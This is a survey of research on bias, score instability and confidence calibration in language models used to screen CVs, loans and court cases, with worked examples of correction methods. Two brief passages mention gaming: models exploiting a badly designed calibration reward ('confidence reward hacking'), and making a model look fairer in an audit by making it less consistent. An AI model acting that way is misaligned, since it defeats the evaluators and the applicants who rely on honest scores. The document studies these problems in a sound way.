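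The name test comes from experiments on human recruiters, in which researchers send employers invented applications that differ only in a sign of identity. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites one with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the reply rate by 2.1 percentage points.

Keita and colleagues tested five language models on 2,484 CVs. They made twelve versions of each CV, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. The models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

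The male and female versions also differed in wording, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of identity. One candidate was an "understanding" professional and "people manager" as a woman, but a "technical" professional and "technical lead" as a man. The researchers therefore gave 300 CVs the same wording in both versions, changing only the name, title and pronouns. The male version then received a higher estimate from three of four models in the role of an ordinary recruiter, and from one of four in the role of an expert. Where this effect was large enough to detect, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

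The order of candidates can also be mistaken for demographic bias. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) gave six models pairs of equally qualified people, and in the main runs always put the candidate from the privileged group first. Reversing the order showed that every model forced to pick one person tended to pick whoever came first. Averaged over both orders, the models leaned towards the candidate from the marginalised group, so testing only the original order could have made them look biased towards the privileged group. Declining to choose between equally qualified candidates would be a better answer, but *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that models don't reliably do so.

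### What a matched test can't show

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, warn that such tests measure how a model responds to an edited CV, not what happens to real applicants. Real CVs also reveal identity through schools, memberships and career gaps. In the hiring data that Anzenberg and colleagues used, models selected racial groups at different rates even without names. A model could therefore ignore names, pass the test, and still reject one group far more often than another. An effect the test finds may change many decisions or hardly any, depending on how many applicants score near the cut-off.

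A score that passes the test isn't necessarily calibrated for each group. Scores that ignore sex can overstate women's risk of reoffending, so in court, giving equal scores to files that differ only in sex can be a fault. The test is easier to interpret in hiring, where few people would accept a name as evidence of how well somebody will work.

### Whether identity changes a model's confidence

Most matched tests compare scores or decisions, but some compare confidence, and the most detailed results on confidence come from medicine. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) gave nine models 2,364 multiple-choice questions from a US medical licensing exam, each about an adult patient. They then added one sentence, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual", and asked again.

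They measured confidence by agreement and not by what the models wrote. Each model answered each question ten times, with the four options in a new order each time, and its confidence was

confidence = 1 − H / ln 4, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and pᵢ is the share of the ten answers that chose option i. Ten identical answers give a confidence of 1, and an even spread over the four options would give 0. Eight answers for one option and two for another give 0.64.

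The table shows the most affected model, OpenBioLLM-70B, and two general-purpose models.

| | OpenBioLLM-70B | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 77.4% | 89.2% | 78.4% |
| Change with "heterosexual" | −2.7 points | −0.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Change with "homosexual" | −7.2 points | −1.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Confidence on the original questions | 74.9% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
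| Change with "homosexual" | −5.5 points | −1.3 points | −0.1 points |
| Brier score on the original questions | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Change with "heterosexual" | +13.5% | −1.6% | +9.0% |
| Change with "homosexual" | +32.0% | +6.0% | +10.8% |

The "heterosexual" sentence is a useful control because any extra sentence might distract a model. An extra sentence alone accounts for part of OpenBioLLM-70B's loss of accuracy, but about 4.6 points of the loss seem to depend on the patient's orientation.

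A Brier score also tends to rise when a model gets more answers wrong, so the higher scores may not show the loss of calibration that Testoni and Calixto infer from them. OpenBioLLM-70B's confidence fell nearly as far as its accuracy, so it didn't become overconfident on average. The evidence is clearer for GPT-4.1 mini, whose accuracy fell by three points while its confidence hardly moved, which raised its overconfidence from about 13 points to 16. For GPT-5.1, the gap between confidence and accuracy stayed at about 3.5 points.

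GPT-5.1 did worse when it had to write its own answer instead of choosing one. In that format, the "homosexual" sentence lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points, from 69.3%, and raised its Brier score by 5.3%. In one case, it correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to cirrhosis of the liver when the sentence was absent. With the sentence added, it attributed the failure to a kidney disease caused by HIV, which nothing in the description supported, and it remained highly confident.

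Combining traits could lower accuracy more than either trait alone. The label "homosexual" lowered one small medical model's accuracy by 2.4 points and "Catholic" lowered it by 1.1, but the two together lowered it by 5.6. A lender or court that tested one trait at a time would miss such an effect.

These results are a reason to run the same test on loan and court files, though we can't predict from them what it would find. Exam questions have an answer key, so Testoni and Calixto could check whether confidence still matched accuracy after the change. A lender could see whether a sentence about religion changed a model's confidence in an applicant, but it would need loan outcomes to know which confidence level was right.

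#### Confidence that follows a stereotype

A model's stated confidence can change even when its ability doesn't. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models by assigning them personas and asking them to estimate how many of ten science questions they could answer. The models then answered the questions in a separate prompt. All three gave higher estimates as an "expert" than as a "layman", although their accuracy was about the same.

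Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet also gave lower estimates when they played women than when they played men, and when they played people under 25 or over 54. GPT-4o's estimates were nearly the same across these groups. The traits belonged to the character the model played, so the study doesn't show that models are less confident about female applicants. It does give employers a reason to be careful with prompts, because one that begins "You are an expert recruiter" may raise a model's confidence without improving its judgements.

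#### Why the pronoun results are hard to read

Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, measured calibration by gender in six small open models. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the male and female pronouns in sentences such as "The lawyer stated that the legal case was won by him". An answer counted as correct if it matched the pronoun that human annotators considered more stereotypical. Good calibration on this test therefore means that a model's confidence fits human stereotypes, so it is not a reason to use the model for hiring.

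Gemma 2 9B had the most extreme results. When the researchers grouped the sentences by the annotators' answer, its expected calibration error on one dataset was 0.07 for male pronouns and 0.90 for female ones. When they grouped them by the model's own answer, male pronouns had the larger error, at 0.44 compared with 0.16 for female ones.

Arithmetic explains much of the reversal. Suppose a model always answers "he" with 95% confidence, and "he" is correct half the time. Its error is 0.05 on sentences where "he" is correct and 0.95 on sentences where "she" is correct, which looks like very poor calibration for women. Its error over all its "he" answers is 0.45. Both results come from the same strong preference for "he".

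An auditor of a lending model could make the same mistake by measuring calibration separately for people who defaulted and people who repaid. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look too optimistic about those who defaulted and too pessimistic about those who repaid. A fair check has to group people by something known before the outcome.

#### Confidence in African languages

In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) gave seven open models the same 500 exam questions in English and in professional translations into 16 African languages. The AUC, which measured how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

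Grimbly also calculated what share of questions a model could answer in an African language, starting with the answers it was most confident in, without exceeding its English error rate. The average was 7.6%, or about 38 of 500 questions. Rescaling the confidence figures improved their calibration but didn't raise this share, because it left the order of the answers unchanged.

These models are also less accurate in African languages, which complicates the comparison. When Grimbly matched accuracy by keeping only the hardest English questions, confidence separated right from wrong answers poorly in English too, and the gap almost disappeared. When it instead compared questions of equal difficulty in English, most of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate on the African-language versions. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the confidence signal is weaker in African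 languages or the questions are just harder for the models. Either way, high confidence is a less reliable sign that an answer in Swahili is correct.

### Scoring the same CV seven times

Before attributing a change in score to a changed name, an auditor has to know how much the score varies when a model scores the same file repeatedly. Ul Haq and colleagues measured this for two decision models, Jev and Laya, and two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They used 572 CVs without names, in 11 pools of 41 to 65 candidates, each for one job. A model rated each CV on seven criteria, such as required skills and seniority, and a fixed formula turned the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Every model scored every CV seven times.

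For each job, the researchers averaged each candidate's seven scores and took the five candidates with the highest averages as the reference shortlist. They then counted how many of those candidates missed the top five in each run.

| | Jev | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Laya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical variation in a CV's score (standard deviation) | 0.5 points | 1.4 points | 4.1 points | 0 |
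| "Fit" or "not fit" labels that differed from the CV's usual label | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Reference shortlist missing from a single run, on average | 2.9% | 18.3% | 29.6% | 0% |

The 11 shortlists have 55 places in total. A single run of Luna left out about 16 of the reference candidates, compared with ten for Sol and one or two for Jev. Sol's scores typically moved by less than 1.5 points out of 100, but this changed almost a fifth of the places on its shortlists because many candidates had similar scores. Both language models also used coarser scales than Jev, which produced more ties at the cut-off. An employer can't switch the variation off, because these models accept only the default randomness setting when they reason before answering.

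#### How the noise hides a demographic effect

Ul Haq and colleagues then added one line to each CV, giving either a name or an explicit statement of the candidate's sex, ethnicity or region of origin. The effects on Jev were small:

- The largest difference in average score was 0.37 points, in favour of candidates who stated an African origin over those who stated a North American one.
- Black names scored 0.24 points higher than White names, and Asian names 0.11 points lower.
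- Female names scored 0.16 points higher than male names.
- No group moved by as much as 0.4 places in the ranking, on average.

Adding a name removed up to 8.2% of the candidates on Jev's original shortlists, about three more people out of 55 than a rerun would. Removal rates were highest for male names and White names. These rates come from a comparison with a CV that had no name, so they include the effect of adding any name.

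Neither GPT-6 model showed a statistically significant difference in score or rank, but that isn't evidence that they treat the groups equally. By a rough calculation, the margin of error when averaged over 572 pairs of CVs is about 0.06 points for Jev and about 0.5 points for Luna, because Luna's scores are noisier. A 0.2-point preference for women would therefore be detectable in Jev's scores but too small to detect in Luna's. Luna would have to score each CV nearly 70 times to be as precise as Jev in a single run.

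Luna's shortlists also vary from run to run. Changing the identity line removed between 24.5% and 50% of shortlisted candidates, but running Luna again with nothing changed removed 29.6%. An auditor who ran each version once could easily mistake this variation for discrimination, or dismiss real discrimination as noise.

Group averages can also hide score changes that matter to one person. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), the language model Gemma summarised the same CV under different names, and Gemma and GPT-4o mini then scored the summaries for fit. When they scored only the evaluative sentence of each summary, no group scored consistently higher or lower. But the range of scores for one CV was about twice as wide as when they scored the CV itself, and differences of two or more points on a ten-point scale were three times as common. Some of that spread might appear even if the name stayed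 the same.

#### Products that employers can buy

Commercial hiring software shows similar variation. In early 2026, Privacy International posted ten identical job advertisements on Manatal and Talenteria and sent a copy of the same CV to each. It also sent ten copies to a single advertisement, then repeated both tests for a second job. The scores differed on both platforms, but a sample of ten copies for each of two jobs is too small to show how often this happens.

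The organisation also had ChatGPT write a CV from the wording of the advertisement. Both platforms scored this CV higher than the human-written one, even though it named no employers or universities. This suggests that the scores depend partly on how closely a CV repeats the advertisement.

#### Sentences for altered court cases

The closest counterpart in criminal law is a Chinese study, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It took 1,100 court judgments, changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial, and asked language models how long the prison sentence should be. At the lowest randomness setting, changing a detail changed the answer in more than 15% of cases on average.

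Hu and colleagues call this inconsistency, but the new detail may have influenced the model or the answer may have changed by chance, which can happen even at that setting. Statistical tests partly separated the two, and 14 of the 15 models had more significant biases than chance would explain. Where a defendant's sex made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences. Defendants registered as rural residents tended to get longer ones. Earlier research had found both patterns among human judges.

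Models with less consistent answers had fewer detectable biases, and raising the randomness setting also reduced the number. Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness masks the bias, which fits the results for Luna. A developer could therefore make a model look fairer in an audit by making its answers less consistent. The models recommended sentences without giving probabilities, so the study doesn't show whether their confidence varied in the same way.

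### When another run would have decided otherwise

An unstable score can be unfair even if it favours no group. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, make this case with statistical models fitted to past cases. They drew 101 random samples from the same COMPAS records, fitted a model to each, and had all 101 predict whether each person in a separate set would be rearrested. If B₀ models predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", out of B in total, the chance that two of them agree about a person is

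self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

The result is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. For about half of the defendants it was below 0.7, meaning the models split roughly 82 to 18 or more evenly. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which sample the model was trained on. A court would normally have only one of these models, and could not tell from its prediction that an equally good model would have predicted the opposite.

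Scores can also vary when a language model is rerun on the same file, with the same consequence for the applicant. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, about the same as Luna's. An applicant whose scores average 71 will fall below the cut-off in 40% of runs. If the employer runs the model once and gets 68, it will reject the applicant with no sign that the score was uncertain. Even a well-calibrated probability wouldn't reveal this, because calibration compares scores with outcomes, not with scores from other runs.

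The same amount of noise can also affect groups unequally. An applicant who averages 80 would be rejected in fewer than 1% of runs. But if one group has thin records, and the model therefore gives most of its members scores close to 70, the decisions about them depend largely on chance, while applicants with detailed records get much the same decision every time.

Cooper and colleagues tested whether predictions were more arbitrary for some groups than for others. The predictions were about equally arbitrary across racial groups on COMPAS, but more arbitrary for men than for women on an older census dataset used to predict income. Such differences were rare across their datasets. This is somewhat reassuring, but it may not hold for language models.

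They also found that models fitted to the same data could have very different error rates for each group. When they combined many models, most of the gaps in error rates between groups shrank to a few percentage points or less. A gap found in a single model may therefore be partly due to chance in which data it was trained on.

#### Human decisions vary too

One reply is that people aren't perfectly consistent either. The criminologists in Farber's study agreed with each other less than the language models did, and the attorneys who judged police stops disagreed on 13% of them. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) uses disagreement between language models to imitate disagreement between recruiters, and its three models reached different final judgements on 39% of CVs.

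This is good reason to doubt that replacing a model with a recruiter would remove the arbitrariness. It does little to justify leaving the arbitrariness in place, though, because a model's variation is much easier to measure and reduce. A recruiter can't read the same CV seven times with no memory of the earlier readings, whereas seven runs of Luna cost about half a cent per CV at the prices Ul Haq and colleagues paid. In the example above, averaging seven scores would cut the chance of rejection for the applicant at 71 from 40% to about 25%.

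Consistency also doesn't show that a model is accurate. Laya gave every CV exactly the same score each time, but on a separate set of 1,759 labelled pairs of CVs and jobs, its AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance. Adding a single line to a CV removed between 12% and 24% of Laya's shortlisted candidates. Jev was far more consistent than Luna but no better at recognising suitable candidates, with an AUC of 0.63 compared with 0.65.

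Perfect repeatability can be worse than variation for a person whom a model underrates. If a varying model wrongly rejects a good applicant in nine runs out of ten, the applicant has about a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten similar applications. If all ten employers use a model that makes the same mistake every time, the applicant has no chance.

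## Ways to correct stated confidence and how well they work

Averaging several runs makes a score steadier, but if a model rates an applicant 20 points too high every time, the average will also be 20 points too high. Methods for correcting such errors differ mainly in how many recorded outcomes they need. Changing the prompt needs none, refitting the model's scores can take hundreds or thousands, and retraining the model usually takes many thousands.

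### Changing the prompt

Asking the model to write its confidence as a number is the simplest change. On the census income task, this greatly improved GPT-4o mini's calibration but hardly helped Llama 3 70B. Words may work better than numbers on some tasks. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) tested 80 models on a hard exam benchmark and found that confidence expressed in words was better calibrated than written percentages or answer probabilities, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is weak evidence about loan files, though, because exam questions have an answer key.

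Another method makes the written numbers less coarse. A model that writes "95%" has also assigned a probability to every other digit it could have written. Merdjanovska and colleagues use all of these probabilities:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d), for d from 0 to 9.

If the model gives the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the units digit a 100% chance of being 5, the confidence is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 5 = 92%.

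On a set of film reviews, this method raised the number of different confidence values from 8 to 630. A user could then reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of the reviews instead of 39.7%. The method gives a lender more cut-offs to choose from, but it barely improved calibration, with average ECE across four datasets falling only from 0.235 to 0.234. It also needs the digit probabilities, which some commercial providers don't release.

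#### Asking for confidence before the answer

In their persona tests, Xu and colleagues had models estimate their score on ten questions before answering them. They also tried this without personas. Compared with asking for each answer and its confidence together, it cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.23 to 0.13 for GPT-4o, from 0.33 to 0.14 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 0.27 to 0.14 for Llama 3 70B.

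The gains came from hard questions. On college biology, where Llama was right about 90% of the time, its calibration error rose from 0.01 to 0.17. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from lowering confidence across all questions, which helps only where a model was overconfident. The method also gives one estimate for ten questions, so a lender couldn't use it to identify the doubtful case among ten applicants.

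Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer a possible reason why separating the two tasks helps. They recorded three small open models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. One simple formula could predict from these numbers how often the model would answer a question correctly, and another could predict the confidence it would write.

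The two formulas relied on almost unrelated patterns. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed below 0.04 in the model that Miao and Ungar examined most closely. In the same model, Miao and Ungar also compared the activations behind high and low confidence with those behind high and low accuracy. The similarity reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. When the model also solved the problem in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so high written confidence went with activations linked to wrong answers.

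Miao and Ungar used the first formula to estimate the right confidence for each question, then adjusted the activations until the model wrote a number close to it. On maths problems, this cut the ECE from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral 7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B. They conclude that the models contain the information needed for calibrated confidence, but the written numbers don't reflect it. This is plausible for exam questions, but nobody has shown it for predictions about people. The method also needs outcome data, because the first formula is fitted to problems with known answers.

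*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap in forecasts, which are closer to what a lender needs. When the model stated 93% confidence, its forecasts were right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, only 44%. An estimate read from the model's activations had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the written numbers. Both ranked the forecasts equally well, with an AUC of 0.76. Because the written numbers were in a useful order, anyone with enough past outcomes can correct their scale without looking inside the model.

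### Refitting scores on past outcomes

Suppose a model gives 200 applicants a 90% chance of doing well in a job, and 140 of them do. The employer can leave the model alone and read every future 90% as 70%. Real scores take many values, so the employer needs a rule that covers all of them. Sinaga and Nair (2025), in *Calibration Meets Reality*, describe the three standard ones:

- **Platt scaling** replaces a score s with 1/(1 + e^−(As + B)), an S-shaped curve. It chooses the A and B that make the recorded outcomes most likely.
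- **Temperature scaling** divides the model's log-odds by a single number T. If T is above 1, every probability moves towards 50%.
- **Isotonic regression** fits a staircase that can have any shape as long as it never goes down. If people scored 80% succeed more often than people scored 85%, it gives both the same value.

The simpler rules need less data but can't correct every kind of error. A temperature of about 2.6 turns 90% into 70%, but it also turns 10% into 30%, even if the 10% was right. It leaves 50% unchanged, so it can't correct a model whose scores are all too high. Platt scaling can shift all the scores in one direction. Isotonic regression can lower the 90% and leave the 10% alone, but a step fitted to only a few people may be wrong by chance.

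Refitting can greatly reduce calibration error. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, four models expressed confidence in words, and the researchers converted each phrase to the middle of its range. The resulting numbers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27, which isotonic regression reduced to between 0.005 and 0.032.

None of the three rules reverses the model's ranking of any two applicants, so they can't fix a model that ranks people badly. The corrected scores also fit only people like those in the records. A lender has outcomes only for the applicants it approved, so a rule fitted to those outcomes may be wrong for the applicants it rejected.

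### When one correction doesn't fit every group

Suppose the 200 applicants in the example consist of two groups of 100, with success rates of 80% and 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who succeed | 80% | 60% |
| Original score | 90% (10 points too high) | 90% (30 points too high) |
| Score after one correction for everyone | 70% (10 points too low) | 70% (10 points too high) |
| Score after a separate correction for each group | 80% | 60% |

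A single correction reduces the ECE across all 200 applicants from 0.20 to zero, but each applicant's score is still wrong by ten points. Group B's scores become more accurate, while group A's go from ten points too high to ten points too low. If the employer interviews anyone whose estimated chance of success is at least 75%, every applicant passes before the correction and none pass after it, even though the real chance for members of group A is 80%.

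Sabir and colleagues refitted their models' pronoun probabilities with a related method. This made the models' confidence more reliable, but they stress that the procedure doesn't address the source of a bias. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) measured the error in the worst-off group for a model that classifies photographs of faces. The error rose from 3.4 percentage points without correction to 3.5 with Platt scaling and 4.8 with temperature scaling, though the model was already well calibrated, which left little room for improvement.

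#### A separate correction for each group

Fitting a separate rule for each group removes the error in the example but requires more data. With 100 people in a group, the observed success rate is typically off by about 4 percentage points. Reducing that to one point takes 1,600 people, and the employer needs about that many at each score it wants to correct.

The groups may also overlap, since every applicant has both a race and a sex. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) tested a simple correction on COMPAS scores. He divided the scores by ten to treat them as probabilities, used records of 1,000 defendants to fit one adjustment for each of five groups (Black, White, Hispanic, male and female), and added up the adjustments that applied to each person. This brought the average error close to zero in all five groups.

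This corrects only each group's average, so scores could still be too high for the riskier half of a group and too low for the safer half. Angelopoulos also proves an upper limit on the remaining error, but that limit is ten times higher for a group one tenth the size.

#### Multicalibration step by step

Multicalibration algorithms also correct the errors within each group. They start from any existing score and a list of groups, which may overlap, and repeat these steps:

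1. For each group and each score, compare the score with the share of those people who had the outcome.
2. Wherever the gap is larger than a chosen tolerance, move those people's scores to the observed share.
3. Stop when no gap exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose a model gives every borrower a 65% chance of repaying, and the lender lists four groups: women, men, younger people and older people. Each combination of sex and age has the same number of borrowers.

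| | Share who repay | Original score | After correcting by sex | After correcting by age at each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 80% | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Older women | 60% | 65% | 70% | 60% |
| Younger men | 70% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| Older men | 50% | 65% | 60% | 50% |

The second round works because the algorithm looks at each score separately. The younger people who now score 70% are all women, and 80% of them repay. The lender ends up with the right score for younger women without having listed them as a group. However, if a score is already right for each sex and each age group but wrong for their combinations, step 1 finds no gap, and the lender has to add the combinations to the list.

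*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to estimates of whether a language model's answer is right. Its groups are sets of prompts and answers, such as all medical questions, but the same procedure would work with groups of applicants.

The amount of data needed depends mostly on the tolerance. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) reports that the number of cases needed grows with 1/ε³, where ε is the tolerated error. Roughly, keeping scores within 5 points means checking about 20 score levels with about 1/0.05² = 400 people each, or 8,000 in total. Halving the tolerance to 2.5 points doubles the number of levels and quadruples the people needed per level, so the total grows eightfold. Adding groups has a much smaller effect, because the number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the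 number of groups. These are growth rates, not exact requirements, and a small group still needs enough members for the lender to measure its outcomes.

Checking the result is also difficult, because even perfectly calibrated scores look miscalibrated in some groups by chance. *MCGrad* (2025), a multicalibration method for very large datasets, accounts for this by scaling each group's error before selecting the largest. Its measure shows how strong the evidence of miscalibration is, which is more useful to an auditor than the raw size of the error.

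#### Using race or sex to correct a score

Each of these corrections by group requires knowing which group a new applicant belongs to. In the example with groups A and B, the employer would add ten points to the shared score for one applicant and subtract ten for another because of their group. Since 1991, American law has forbidden employers to adjust the results of employment tests by race or sex. American credit law forbids lenders to treat applicants differently on those grounds, and outside mortgages it mostly stops them from asking about race. Courts have had more freedom to consider sex, as with Wisconsin's separate tools for men and women.

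A lender could use race only to check its scores and base the corrections on other facts, such as income or the length of a credit history. This works if those facts explain why the groups differ; otherwise, the ten-point errors remain. If a permitted fact separates the groups almost perfectly, as a postcode might, using it amounts to using race.

A lender that leaves race out of the correction knowingly keeps scores that are too low for one group. When correcting by race is lawful and the records are sound, accuracy is a reason to do it. When the records come from unequal policing, correcting by race would build the difference in policing into the scores, so a court has more reason to be careful than a lender.

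### Training a model to report honestly

A developer can also train the model itself to state better probabilities, by penalising it according to a proper scoring rule. Under a proper rule, a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. The Brier score is one. If the true chance of repayment is p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

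The first term on the right doesn't depend on the stated probability, and the second is zero only if q equals p. For a borrower with a 70% chance of repaying, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%. If the penalty were instead the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome, it would average 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training would push the model toward false certainty.

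Ordinary training for reasoning gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so its stated confidence makes no difference to its reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = correct − (q − correct)², where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Under the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding one point for a correct answer fixes this. A model that states its true chance p of being right then scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so an answer more likely to be right always has a higher expected score. The logarithmic score is also proper, but using it in place of the Brier penalty brings the problem back. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so would score about −0.19 on average,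 while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing.

| | Accuracy on the trained task | ECE on the trained task | ECE on six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
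| The same, with a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on the trained task with little loss of accuracy. It also reduced the error on other tasks, but only to 0.21, which is still large. A lender that bought a model trained this way on general questions would have no reason to trust its estimates of the probability of loan default without testing them. Prompting helped much less than training. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained only on right answers to analyse its own uncertainty, its expected calibration error (ECE) on the trained task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

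Other researchers have varied this method. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier score to the confidence number that the model writes, and proves that the model scores best by writing the available number closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) makes the reward for a right answer depend on the stated confidence, and demonstrates "confidence reward hacking", in which models exploit a badly designed reward, on practical datasets.

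Predicting loan repayment is simpler in one respect, because the outcome is fixed and the model can't substitute an easier one. A developer could apply the Brier penalty directly to the stated chance of repayment. But this would require thousands of repayment records, and a lender with that many could also fit an ordinary statistical model. Such a model did better than the language models on the census income task.

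### Decision models

TypeSafe released Jev, the first widely tested decision model, on September 15, 2026. The caller sends a text or a record and one or more questions. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, the caller can ask Jev to choose one of several options (a Choice), grade the input on a scale the caller describes (a Score), or give the probability that a claim is true (a Noul). A later version can also mark an area in an image. A lender could send one loan file with two Nouls, "This borrower will default within a year" and "This file is incomplete", and Jev would evaluate each separately.

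TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. The method aims to make answers given with 80% confidence correct 80% of the time. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) points out that the company has not published Jev's architecture, training data or reward. Outsiders can test the probabilities, but without these details they can't check how TypeSafe produced them.

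*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open imitation that shows how such training could work. It picks an option at random according to the model's own probabilities. The reward is 1 minus the option's stated probability if the option is right, and minus that probability if it is wrong. Suppose the model gives "will repay" a probability of 90% when the true chance is 70%. The average reward for that option is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so training lowers its probability. At 70%, the average reward is zero and training stops lowering it. On average, this training changes the model in the same way as training on the Brier score, but half as strongly.

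*SanSi* (2026) points out that without the stated probability in the reward, a model would learn to put all its probability on the most likely option, as with the biased coin. The paper also compared the new reward with ordinary training on labelled examples. The new reward gave a lower ECE in all three runs (0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100) and about the same accuracy.

#### What the first 28 studies found

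Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers on decision models that appeared between September 19 and 24, 2026. The clearest gains were in speed and cost. Jev typically answered in 0.15 to 0.45 seconds, and several studies reported fees tens to hundreds of times lower than those of the most advanced language models.

The review found no sign that the interface itself makes answers more accurate. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 21 did not compare it with the obvious alternative of reading answer probabilities from an ordinary language model. The five that clearly did found little or no difference. In one, two versions of the same underlying model had AUCs of 0.972 with the interface and 0.950 without it, and the same calibration error after temperature scaling. Jev was less accurate than stronger language models on harder tasks, for example by 5.8 percentage points on a test about contracts.

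Jev's calibration varied from task to task. In a study of crash reports, its probabilities implied that the events were present in 4.8% of cases, but people found them in 2.7%. Refitting on past cases reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. In another study, the ECE was 0.047 over all the test sets combined, but the median per test set was 0.168, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, as they do for groups A and B. A lender that looked only at the combined figure would have thought the model needed no correction.

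The wording of the options also matters. In one study, swapping the labels "yes" and "no" between two definitions reduced Jev's AUC from 0.815 to 0.581, so an employer who rewrites a question has to test the probabilities again.

These papers cover the first nine days of one product, and none concerns court, credit or hiring decisions. Later work has confirmed some of their findings. Dai and colleagues found that decision models offered some of the best value on simulated cases. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had eight decision models choose the better of two answers. The models were more consistent than language models from 2026 and 37 times cheaper, but each was biased in at least three of twelve tests. All eight changed some verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical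 model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

Good calibration did not protect against these biases. A model can be right on 70% of the cases to which it assigns 70% confidence, even if something that should not matter affects which cases those are. An employer who uses a decision model to compare two candidates should at least run each comparison in both orders.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't try to correct the number. It turns a model's probabilities into a list of possible outcomes and guarantees how often the list will contain the true one. Suppose a lender wants the list to be right 90% of the time and has records of 99 past borrowers:

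1. For each past borrower, note the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
2. Sort these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th, which might be 35%.
3. For a new applicant, list every outcome to which the model gives at least 35%.

The model lists only "repay" for an applicant with an 82% chance of repaying, but "repay or default" for one with a 55% chance, which shows the loan officer that the second prediction is inconclusive.

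The guarantee assumes only that the new applicant comes from the same population as the past ones. If so, the new applicant is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the list contains the true outcome in 90 of them. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, though poor ones lead to more lists that name both outcomes. The assumption fails if a recession changes who applies or who repays, or if the past borrowers include only people whom a loan officer approved.

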